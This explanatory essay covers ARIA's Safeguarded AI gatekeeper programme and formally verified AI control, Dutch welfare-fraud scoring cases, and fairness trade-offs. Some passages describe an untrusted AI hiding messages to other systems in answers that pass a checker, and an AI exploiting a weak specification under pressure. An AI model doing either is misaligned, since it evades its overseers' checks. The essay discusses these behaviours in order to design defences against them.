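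The plan relies on the fact that checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but confirming that 89 and 97 do takes only one multiplication. Similarly, people can accept a proof from an AI they don't trust if they trust the checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code that they have verified themselves.

An untrustworthy AI might still hide information, such as a message to another system, in an answer that passes the check. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit of information. But most practical problems have many acceptable answers. If 1,000 schedules would keep a grid stable, the choice among them can carry about ten bits. Where requiring a unique answer is too strict, Ammann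 would accept a cap on the number of bits the choice can carry.

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas, each intended to refute a claim sceptics make. The first would build the languages and software for models, specifications and proofs, to refute the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. The second, on machine learning, would show that a provably safe controller could also perform better than existing ones. The third, on applications, would get an organisation to use such a controller.

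He also had a political aim. If the programme could show that this route would yield enough economic value and make superhuman AI safe within 15 years, rival countries and companies might agree to use such AI only behind gatekeepers.

### What the guarantee is worth if the model is wrong

Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most one in a million, provided the world model is right, and that the model has a one in a hundred chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the proof says nothing, so the worst case is that harm is certain:

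P(harm) = P(harm | model right) × P(right) + P(harm | model wrong) × P(wrong)
≤ 0.000001 × 0.99 + 1 × 0.01
≈ 0.01

The total bound is about one in a hundred, which is 10,000 times weaker than the bound from the proof alone. Some improvements would tighten it much more than others.

| Improvement | Bound on the probability of harm |
|---|---|
| None | 0.010001 |
| A proof 1,000 times stronger | 0.010000001 |
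| A model that is wrong half as often | 0.005001 |
| A monitor and backup that prevent 99% of the harm when the model is wrong | 0.000101 |

Once the proof is this strong, further work on it is almost worthless, and effort should go into improving the model and handling its failures. The table also shows that run-time monitoring is useful because the guarantee is conditional. This answers Hatfield-Dodds, who commented under Ammann's post that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. The comment is still fair criticism of the word "guaranteed", which suggests a risk of one in a million when the realistic figure is one in a hundred.

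The verifier cannot supply the one-in-a-hundred figure either. Someone has to estimate it from experience with similar models, and the estimate may be poor. Suppose better insulation means the tank's water loses only 5% of its extra heat each hour instead of 10%. With the heater on full, *x* then climbs towards 4 / 0.05 = 80, and the water approaches boiling point even though the proof contains no mistake.

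For a system that acts repeatedly, Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof covering *n* steps will meet its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step a second and an ε of one in a million, this guaranteed probability is about 92% over a day and practically zero over a year. The system may still be safe after a year, but the proof gives almost no assurance of it. They suggest approving an AI for a short period at a time. A year of one-hour approvals covers as many steps as one year-long approval, so this helps mainly because each check is easier and can start from fresh measurements.

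### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that mathematical proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to prove that the landing software of NASA's Perseverance rover would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed. By one analysis, software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

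Dickson thinks the most serious AI threats are much harder to model than a landing. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an AI that checks whether a DNA sequence is too dangerous to manufacture. According to Dickson, predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated.

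A simulation also requires information about its starting conditions, which can take a lot of data to describe. In 2024 researchers at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues note in a footnote that even a perfect understanding of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. They propose to infer such facts cautiously from data. Dickson objects that collecting this information is often the most difficult and expensive part of the work.

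Ammann replies that a world model has to be accurate but not exact. A prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true without specifying what the temperature will be. She wants "sound over-approximations", models that allow everything that could really happen and some things that couldn't. If nothing such a model allows leads to harm, nothing in reality does either.

In the tank, the engineers could assume that the water loses somewhere between 5% and 15% of its extra heat each hour. In the worst case it keeps 95%, so they would limit the heater to 2 degrees an hour, because 0.95 × 40 + 2 = 40. They don't need to measure the insulation exactly, and they only need to know that the starting temperature is below 60 °C. This answers the complaint about initial conditions well, at least for simple systems. However, it halves the heater's usable power, and someone still has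 to choose the range. If the water loses only 3% an hour, it can reach almost 87 °C.

Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people the same way, with a model that lists what a person might do and assigns no probabilities. Suppose a pedestrian can move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. She can move at most 6 metres in the next two seconds, so a car that stays farther away than that during this time cannot hit her, whatever she intends. Such a model would have allowed for Elaine Herzberg crossing outside a crosswalk, which Uber's software did not. But people on pavements are usually much closer than 6 metres to traffic, so a car that obeyed this rule would hardly move in a city. Mobileye's engineers face the same trade-off when they choose how hard to assume the car ahead might brake.

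Ammann proposes a narrower question about viruses than Dickson's. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to show that no pairing of its proteins with those on the surface of human cells lets it in. This requires modelling a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius rather than a whole body. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann admits that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities. The test would also miss a danger Dickson points out, that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA without a virus having to get in.

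In a comment under the same post, Steve Omohundro, another co-author, proposes a proof that does not involve the biology. A safety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make any others. A computer can easily check whether a sequence is on the list. The board would judge harm, which seems right, although researchers would have to wait for approval of any new sequence.

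Dickson also says that proponents want to guarantee a 0% failure rate. Martínez Suñé answers that a specification can include probabilities of harm, so the approach does not depend on reaching zero. Dickson's description is unfair on this point, but the objection about world models applies equally to a guarantee that the probability of harm is below one in a million.

### Bounded domains

Ammann also replies that the method has a limited scope. It suits fields with a solid scientific understanding and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She doesn't consider it promising for chatbots either, because natural language is too open-ended to specify.

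This answers many of Dickson's examples but raises a harder objection. Hatfield-Dodds says that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to show that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of near-future AI in general to show that it is important. A gatekeeper for the power grid would not stop a chatbot from helping someone make a weapon. Ammann responds that many narrow applications could add up to wide coverage, and that securing power, water and software would limit the damage from any dangerous AI, including one that no gatekeeper controls. This is a reasonable case for the work, but a more modest one than the case for a general way of making advanced AI safe.

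Hatfield-Dodds also called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the idea was less than a year old. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it still has time to produce a demonstration.

### Can anyone specify harm?

Dickson doubts that anyone can write a formal definition of harm. A genuine photograph presented out of context can mislead people, for example, and it isn't clear whether that makes it misinformation. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague at the edges. They also warn against replacing it with something easier to measure, because a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions can stop doing so once a powerful system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

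ARIA's original plan contained a sample specification for physical injury. In simplified form it reads:

P(someone is injured with the AI acting, but would not have been if it had done nothing) ≤ *p*

The comparison is necessary because people get injured for reasons unrelated to the AI. But "nothing" needs a definition too. For a grid controller, it could mean leaving every power station at its current output, which would soon cause blackouts. The controller could then cause a blackout without violating the specification, provided the same people would have been hurt anyway. If "nothing" means handing over to human operators, the same blackout would violate the specification. Choosing between these baselines is a decision about responsibility, though it looks like a technical detail.

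Ammann would not try to define safety completely. Engineers can specify which states a particular system must not enter, and the verifier can then check only that the backup controller could still bring the system to safety after the next couple of steps. This makes the proof easier, but someone still has to list the states. She argues, fairly, that most other approaches to AI safety face the same problem, and that a written specification has the advantage that outsiders can read it and object.

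### The pivot

On 28 November 2025 ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the agency had stopped the machine-learning strand. ARIA had planned to give £18 million to one non-profit to develop the AI components of the gatekeeper, and had funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare bids. In an interview, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He had come to think he would probably reject every bid, because general-purpose models would soon have the necessary skills. ARIA's chief technology officer, when told this, asked why they didn't stop at once.

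Ammann later succeeded him as director, and he became an adviser. Her new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), gives two reasons for the change. AI progress had been faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million into tools. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient.

ARIA's second reason, which marks the larger change of purpose, is that events have disproved its hypothesis that dangerous models might not become openly available. A gatekeeper restrains an AI only if the AI's owner chooses to use one. An attacker with a dangerous model will not, but will still have to get past the target's defences. The programme has therefore shifted from containing powerful AI to strengthening the things it might attack.

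The tools are meant to let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs. They include a common mathematical language for combining different kinds of model, and a database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof. The first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems such as energy networks, but let existing ones finish. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use.

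HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, provided good evidence that verified software can resist attack. Its verified components held up against skilled attackers on real vehicles, including a helicopter with people on board. The work was slow and expensive, and ARIA hopes that AI will make it cheap. In May 2026 ARIA invited teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and by December it was accepting proposals on a rolling basis. Funded teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each system they produce.

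A proof of security assumes a particular kind of attacker. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. A separate team can look for such gaps by attacking the system, since the proof itself would not reveal them.

The new focus also suits the critics better. A program's surroundings are much easier to model than a human body, so the model is less likely to be wrong. Dickson supports verifying code for power plants and water treatment, and Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software. One commenter under Ammann's post objected that better software security is "not really an AI safety agenda". In system-safety terms, that depends on the hazard. A verified firewall is a relevant constraint on an AI-assisted attacker trying to take control of a water plant, but it does not help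 when the hazard is a model giving dangerous advice.

### From proving to specifying

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues treated automated proving as a research problem and described how developers might train a specialised system for it. Ammann reported in early 2025 that success rates on miniF2F, a test of formal mathematics, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. AI systems now write computer-checked proofs of major theorems.

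This does not make every proof easy. Ammann's thesis warns that a direct proof about a neural network controlling a power grid may remain infeasible, and recommends training a second network to produce a certificate that is easier to check. But for a growing range of problems, stating the right thing to prove is now a scarcer skill than finding the proof.

Mathematicians have an advantage here because the statement of a famous theorem is usually short and many experts have examined it. A specification for a firewall or a grid is longer and new, and perhaps only its authors have read it. Even the tank's one-line specification has a serious gap. An AI that has to save energy while keeping the water below 60 °C could keep it at 35 °C and supply a correct proof. Legionella bacteria, which cause a dangerous form of pneumonia, grow well at that temperature. A stronger prover would not help, and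 someone who knew about the bacteria would have to add a minimum temperature. Hazard analysis is meant to catch this kind of omission.

Dalrymple argues that proof-checkers give AI systems feedback that is hard to cheat, because a program must be correct in all cases, not only those a tester tried. The proof is hard to cheat, but a system under pressure to succeed can still exploit a weak specification. Ammann writes that, as proving improves, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

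ARIA is therefore funding ways for people to examine specifications with AI's help. A model could search for the strangest behaviour that a specification permits and show it to an engineer, who might notice the lukewarm tank. Ammann does not want to fully automate the modelling, because that would expose the result to the AI's mistakes or deception. She acknowledges in her thesis that how much AI can help still depends on its reliability and alignment.

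Dickson had predicted much of this in the 2024 critique, accepting that AI would probably help with proofs but arguing that the greatest challenges came earlier, in modelling and specification. Dickson expected major help with these earlier steps only from superintelligent AI, if at all. This view now looks too pessimistic for software, where AI already does weeks of skilled work, but no one has yet shown that AI can supply trustworthy models of viruses or human behaviour.

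### Whose view of acceptable risk?

Even with a perfect model and an unlimited prover, someone would still have to choose the *p* in the specification. ARIA created a separate strand for this question, with £3.4 million, about 6% of the programme's budget. It chose six teams from economics, law, policy, the social sciences and philosophy. The teams will develop ways for the people a system affects to deliberate about specifications and acceptable risks, and mathematical methods for combining their views when they disagree.

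One well-known method is the bargaining solution of the mathematician John Nash, which multiplies the sides' gains over having no agreement together and chooses the option with the highest product. The sides might be, for example, households that want cheaper electricity and patients who depend on medical equipment at home and want fewer blackouts.

| Plan for the grid | Gain to households | Gain to patients | Sum | Product |
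|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little spare capacity | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Moderate spare capacity | 5 | 4 | 9 | 20 |
| Ample spare capacity | 2 | 6 | 8 | 12 |

Nash's method selects moderate capacity, whereas adding the gains would select the plan that helps the patients least. Neither calculation shows which method is fair, and both assume that people can express what they want as a number. Ammann's thesis adds that information about people's attitudes to risk will often be incomplete.

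The strand takes up Khlaaf and Myers West's demand that AI companies let someone other than the developer decide how much risk is tolerable. But a research project has no authority to make that decision for a country. The 2024 plan included procedures for groups of stakeholders to make "go/no-go decisions" about deployments. Ammann's list of open problems for the strand no longer mentions these procedures, and instead includes the question of which institutions could keep the technology accountable and open to challenge. Unless a regulator or legislature adopts the results, whoever commissions the grid controller will still choose *p*.

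## Welfare-fraud scoring in the Netherlands

Officials who use software to decide whom to suspect of fraud may disagree with the people they check about what counts as a loss, whereas everyone who uses an electricity grid agrees that a blackout is one. Officials worry about public money, while someone under investigation may lose income, privacy or a home.

Dutch authorities have tried this kind of scoring several times. Dobbe discusses two cases in one passage: SyRI, a risk-profiling system that a court struck down in 2020, and the childcare-benefits scandal. The cases are separate, and only the scandal is known to have involved false accusations on a large scale.

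### SyRI

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, let public bodies combine their files to look for benefit, allowance and tax fraud. Municipalities, the tax administration and other agencies could ask the Minister of Social Affairs to run it for a joint project. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts, education and health insurance, and The Hague District Court (2020) found it hard to think of any personal data that did not qualify.

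A foundation replaced names and addresses with codes, and its software compared the records with a set of risk indicators, for example renting several lock-up garages and registering several vehicles within a short time. Each match added points, and anyone who scored above a cut-off became a potential hit. The foundation then restored the names, and government analysts decided which hits deserved a "risk report", which marked someone as worth investigating. The reports could stay in a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the people they were about.

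Rarer indicators earned more points, which is questionable because a rare trait need not be linked to fraud. Owning a unicycle, for example, is rare but presumably no more common among people who commit benefit fraud than among those who don't. The state replied that inspectors had validated the indicators, but it gave the court no way to check this.

Civil-rights groups and a trade union federation sued the state. On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion, and that risk profiles are not unlawful in themselves. But it objected that nobody outside the government could verify how SyRI worked. The state called the model a "simple decision tree" but kept it secret, arguing that people would otherwise adapt their behaviour.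 The court therefore could not tell whether the model singled people out for being poor or having a migrant background. The state had used SyRI only in "problem districts", which made this risk more serious. Analysts checked the hits, but this did not satisfy the court because their method was secret too.

The court did not find that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone, and it knew of only five projects since the legislation took effect. SyRI may not have used machine learning. Dobbe writes that it used statistical learning, but the court found no sign that it used deep learning or data mining, although the law allowed both. The case is better evidence about control structures, because anyone affected by a wrong indicator could not see it and so could not give the feedback that would have corrected it.

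### The childcare-benefits scandal

Dobbe reports that the Dutch tax administration wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare-benefit fraud. Many fell into debt and had to sell their homes or cars, and some cases ended in divorce or suicide. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives a figure of nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or children of migrants. The two figures do not necessarily conflict, since one is for families and the other for parents. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

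The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the administration had used a risk-classification system. Dobbe examines it with Leveson's four conditions for a controller:

| Condition | In the scandal, according to Dobbe |
|---|---|
| Goal | No safeguards against harming families |
| Means of acting | Officials based decisions on the system's output |
| Means of observing | The system used illegitimate inputs |
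| Model of the process | Nothing in it represented what a false accusation does to a family |

Officials had ample means to act, but families had no equally effective way within the control structure to stop or reverse a wrong decision. Dobbe would therefore include legal protection among the safety constraints.

Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, used STPA to examine how the tax administration's offices worked together. Several divisions recorded fraud signals in a shared database under different standards, so caseworkers could not tell who had entered or changed a signal. Staff also ticked a box marked "1x1" to mark cases that needed further assessment. Caseworkers at the debt-collection centre had been misinformed that the tick meant proven fraud, so a family lost its right to a personal payment plan. The tick was stored and displayed correctly, but caseworkers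 in one office misunderstood what another office meant by it.

The administration also kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. People stayed on it for 4.8 years on average. Risk models flagged any new signal about them for a manual check, and until 2019 the administration used data from the list to train and test those models. Suppose 1,000 families are on such a list, 1,000 similar families are not, and 10% of each group have made a mistake. If officials check 80% of the listed families and 5% of the others, they find 80 mistakes among the listed families and five among the others. A model trained on these results, with unchecked families counted as correct, would rate listed families as 16 times as risky, although both groups have the same rate of mistakes.

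Serious harm therefore did not require a technical malfunction. The models can still be faulted, since Dobbe says that algorithms discriminated by ethnicity and income, and software can do that while working as designed. He also says that AI played a central role, but the mechanisms in the STPA suggest a smaller one, because much of the harm they describe came from a list, a tick box and a badly coordinated database. The analysis is only two pages long and relies heavily on one consultancy's report, so it cannot show how much of the harm each mechanism caused.

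It would have been easy to write a useful constraint that barred any office from treating a family as fraudulent until someone had recorded proof and the family had been given a chance to answer. Software could have enforced part of this by blocking an accusation from being passed on unless both steps were recorded.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, hoping to avoid such a scandal. The model would replace caseworkers' initial review of each welfare application and flag those worth investigating. Investigators can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced. More than half of investigations of applications found nothing wrong, and the city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

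The safeguards were extensive. The city chose a type of model whose predictions people can easily trace to particular inputs. The model used 15 inputs, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city commissioned outside advice, tested for bias and gave journalists the code. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national register of government algorithms, one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate, and a third would make the final decision.

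Engineers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and tested it on old applications, where its flags had no consequences. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, found that the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

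The city then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that officials had judged worth investigating, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and it did the reverse among the other cases. In tests, this almost eliminated the gap between the two groups. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they had biases of their own.

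| Who or what did the flagging | More likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women; Dutch nationals |
| Original model | Men; non-Dutch nationals |
| Reweighted model in the live pilot | Women; Dutch nationals |

The 2023 pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It probably flagged more because officials had labelled more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A higher threshold could have corrected for this distribution shift, but not for the new bias.

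The reason the bias reversed is less clear. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, but chance might account for some of that. If the model scored 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. If it wrongly flagged 240 men and 293 women, chance would be a poor explanation.

The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

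The city had decided what to measure and stopped when the results were bad, which can be counted as a success for safety management. But the fairness researcher Hilde Weerts points out, in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, that people can only really establish discrimination once it has happened. That is a good reason to test without consequences for as long as possible. The city could have run the reweighted model in the background on a new batch of applications before using it to send investigators to anyone. Stopping also returned the work to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times.

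### Why one fairness formula could not settle the matter

Amsterdam's main fairness measure was the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports compared it with other measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flagged, among those not worth investigating (false-positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
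| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants worse on the last, since flags against them were more often mistaken. These figures imply that officials had judged about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants worth investigating. When base rates differ between groups, the measures usually conflict.

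An identity that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova made well known shows why. Take a group of *N* people, of whom a share *p* are worth investigating. The model misses a share *m* of those people, and a share *v* of its flags are correct (its precision). Then:

1. The number of correct flags is (1 − *m*) · *p* · *N*.
2. For each correct flag there are (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is (1 − *m*) · *p* · *N* · (1 − *v*)/*v*.
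3. The false-positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the (1 − *p*) · *N* people who are not worth investigating:

false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate, only *p* can differ on the right-hand side, so different base rates force different false-positive rates. Suppose the precision is 0.6 and the miss rate 0.4 in both groups, with 1,000 people in each:

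| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | 200 (20%) | 400 (40%) |
| Correct flags | 120 | 240 |
| Wrong flags | 80 | 160 |
| Not worth investigating | 800 | 600 |
| False-positive rate | 80/800 = 10% | 160/600 ≈ 27% |

An innocent person in group B is nearly three times as likely to face an investigation as one in group A, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups. To lower the share of innocent people flagged in group B to 10%, the city could allow only 60 wrong flags there. At the same precision, that leaves 90 correct flags, so the model would miss 77.5% of the cases in group B, compared with 40% in group A. If the city could instead keep all 240 correct flags, precision in group B would rise to 0.8, and a flag would be more reliable there than in group A. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or in extreme cases, such as a model that never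 flags anyone wrongly.

The identity allows a more accurate model to narrow several gaps at once, but not to close all of them. Lighthouse Reports claims more than the identity implies when it compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing one bias always increases another.

The base rates are also open to dispute because they come from officials' judgements, and the city admitted that its labels were partly subjective. If investigators have looked harder at migrants, they will have found more errors among them. A formula applied to those labels cannot reveal the officials' mistakes, though it can distribute them evenly.

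A measure of equality also does not limit how many people the model may wrongly flag. A model that wrongly flags 18% of every group is perfectly fair by Amsterdam's measure. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients, raised this objection in March 2022, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running all of them through an algorithm was disproportionate. The city had already dropped age and some other variables on the council's advice, but it did not follow the council's advice to drop the project.

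### Vagueness and hard choices

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that mathematics alone cannot resolve disputes like this one, because there is no agreed boundary between safe and unsafe systems. They compare the problem to the ancient puzzle of when a heap of sand stops being a heap if someone removes one grain at a time. They distinguish three philosophical answers and link each to a kind of feedback that AI developers could seek.

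| Account of vagueness | Is there an exact boundary? | Favoured feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | Yes, but people may not know where it is | Preference learning: infer people's values from their choices |
| Ontic incomparabilism | No, and no amount of information would reveal one | Refusal: let people reject the system |
| Semantic indeterminism | Only where a community agrees on one | Equitable outcomes: measure and reduce differences between groups |

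In their view, each kind of feedback is incomplete. Amsterdam trained a model on officials' past choices, heard the Participation Council's refusal and measured differences between groups. Together these were something like all the kinds of feedback, and each pointed to a different decision.

Dobbe and colleagues call such decisions "hard choices", a term from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options are "on a par" if people can compare them but neither is better and they are not equally good. A common test for equality is to improve one option slightly. If a career in music and one in law were equally good, an extra €10 a year would make one of them better. Someone choosing between them would probably still be torn, so they are not equally good. Preventing wrongful investigations and protecting public money may be on a par in the same way.

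Chang's idea of parity concerns one person's choice. Dobbe and colleagues extend it to groups with different interests and unequal power, where it is harder to apply. A welfare recipient and a finance official may each have a clear ranking of the options, but if their rankings conflict, resolving the conflict calls for a political procedure whether or not any options are on a par.

Their remedy is to give the people affected a way to object throughout development. These people would have a say in what the system is for, which inputs it uses, how developers test it, and whether anyone can leave it or change it once it is running. If serious dissent persists, not building the system should remain an option. Someone who needs welfare can hardly leave the system, so the ability to change it matters more. In Amsterdam, welfare recipients could give their views but had no veto, and members of the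 elected city council learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

### Can a formula still define safety?

Safety may be possible to formalise even though the concept is vague. "Adult" is also vague, but a law can set the age at 18. An age of 17 or 19 might have served as well, but 18 works because a legislature had the authority to choose it. Dobbe and colleagues partly accept this, since they say that deliberation can make the options in a hard choice "technically commensurable". Engineers can then write the result of that deliberation as a formula.

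The argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a formula needs a legitimate author. SyRI shows that this is not enough. It was based on an act of parliament, but the court still struck it down because the people it affected could not check how it worked. They also need to be able to challenge a formula in cases its authors did not foresee. The heap puzzle is most relevant here. A law about adulthood can use one number for decades, but the ways a fraud check can hurt someone are harder to list in advance.

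People who work on preference learning could object that they do not propose a fixed formula. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by Dobbe and colleagues, describes a machine that tries to satisfy human preferences, starts out uncertain about what they are, and learns about them from human behaviour. Because protest is a form of behaviour, such a machine could treat it as evidence that its estimate of those preferences was wrong. The philosopher William MacAskill similarly proposes rules for acting when one is unsure which moral theory is right. An official could rate each option under several theories and give more weight to the more plausible theories, if the ratings can be put on a common scale.

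Nor does mathematics have to rank every pair of options. Suppose officials score each setting of a fraud model as

errors found − *w* × wrongful investigations

where *w* is the number of errors they would leave undiscovered to spare one innocent person an investigation. They cannot agree on *w*, but they all put it between 1 and 3.

| Setting | Errors found | Wrongful investigations | Score if *w* = 1 | Score if *w* = 3 |
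|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag many people | 100 | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| Flag fewer people | 60 | 15 | 45 | 15 |
| Flag fewer, with a worse model | 55 | 20 | 35 | −5 |

The middle setting beats the worse model for every value of *w*, so the software can discard the worse model. Which of the other two is better depends on *w*, and the software can leave that decision to people. It can therefore identify something very like a hard choice without resolving it. People can use this method without accepting epistemicism, the view that vague words have hidden exact boundaries, so Dobbe and colleagues tie the formal approaches too closely to that view.

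This is a strong reply to the claim that formal methods must conceal hard choices, but it leaves open who sets the range for *w*. Welfare recipients might want it to reach 50, which would rule out the first two settings in favour of no model. Learning *w* from behaviour is also unpromising. People who hand over bank statements to get a benefit may still mind doing so, and watching them more closely to learn their preferences would add to the intrusion. Officials' behaviour is easier to record, but Smart Check learned from it, and a model trained this way can reproduce the officials' biases.

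### How Dutch public bodies manage such systems

Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 professionals at ten Dutch public organisations for *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*. Some built or managed machine-learning systems, and others supervised their use.

The interviewees' concerns fell into five groups: complicated organisations, weak safety culture, lack of knowledge, poor data or models, and the complexity of the systems themselves. Some of their examples resemble the benefits scandal. One interviewee described a citizen who repeatedly faced wrong decisions because the office that received certain data understood it differently from the office that supplied it. They discovered the misunderstanding only when everyone involved met. Another interviewee knew of an organisation that used a model despite its very low accuracy.

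They also described incentives that work against safety. Organisations that were open about their algorithms attracted the most criticism, so others kept quiet about theirs. One supervisor said that with checklists, "people stop thinking". Managers expected quick savings, although employees who check a model's output usually need more skill than before. External consultants took some knowledge with them when their contracts ended.

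Delfos and colleagues then identified four ideas from system safety that nobody had raised: explicit safety goals and constraints, designs that deal with causes outside the software, a control structure for safety, and the tendency of systems to drift towards higher risk. For example, interviewees wanted to address bias by correcting the data or the model, whereas Delfos and colleagues would start with the practices that produced the data.

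The researchers also present the study as a test of systems theory, but it is weaker in that role. They took their initial categories from Leveson's work, counted matching answers as support for the theory, and treated missing ideas as gaps in the interviewees' thinking, so almost no set of interviews could have counted against the theory. Because the questions were also broad, an interviewee who never mentioned safety constraints may still work somewhere that has them.

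Explicit constraints were plausibly absent, and their absence matters more than the philosophical limits of formalisation. The rule that would have protected families in the benefits scandal can be written in one sentence, and Amsterdam could have set a maximum share of applicants whom its model might wrongly flag. Neither was mathematically difficult, but someone with authority had to set the limit, publish it and accept being held to it.

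## The International AI Safety Report and the dispute over what safety means

In the Dutch welfare cases, officials and the people they checked disagreed about which losses to prevent. AI researchers have a similar disagreement about what their whole field should prevent. Some use "AI safety" to mean preventing harms of every kind, from biased software to human extinction, while others mean only preventing catastrophes.

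The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) attempted to give governments a common account of the evidence. Britain commissioned it after hosting an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it. Ninety-six experts contributed, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The writers had full control of the content and recommended no specific policies.

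### The 2025 edition

The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and groups its risks into three classes.

| Class | Risks |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyberattacks; biological and chemical attacks |
| Malfunctions | Unreliability; bias; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Effects on jobs; a gap between countries in AI research; market concentration and single points of failure; damage to the environment; loss of privacy; copyright infringement |

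The International AI Safety Report's classes of risk overlap because some are losses and others are possible causes of losses. Leveson would call environmental damage a loss and an unreliable model a possible cause. When software wrongly accuses a migrant family of fraud, for example, the cause may be bias, and the accusation may also invade the family's privacy.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's gloomy conclusions about safeguards. The report finds that several technical methods can help, but many of the best have serious limitations. Developers cannot estimate risks numerically or give guarantees as engineers in other safety-critical fields can. No training method reliably prevents even plainly unsafe behaviour, and tests often miss hazards because their conditions differ from real-world conditions.

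The report also recommends looking beyond the model. It describes system safety as the use of engineering and management principles to control hazards throughout a system's life, and this description covers organisations and human factors. That is close to Leveson's view. But the passage appears in a part called "Technical approaches to risk management", and Dobbe points out that the executive summary omits it.

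### The 2026 edition

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed its subject to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, partly to complement the work of a new UN scientific panel on AI. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), that panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026.

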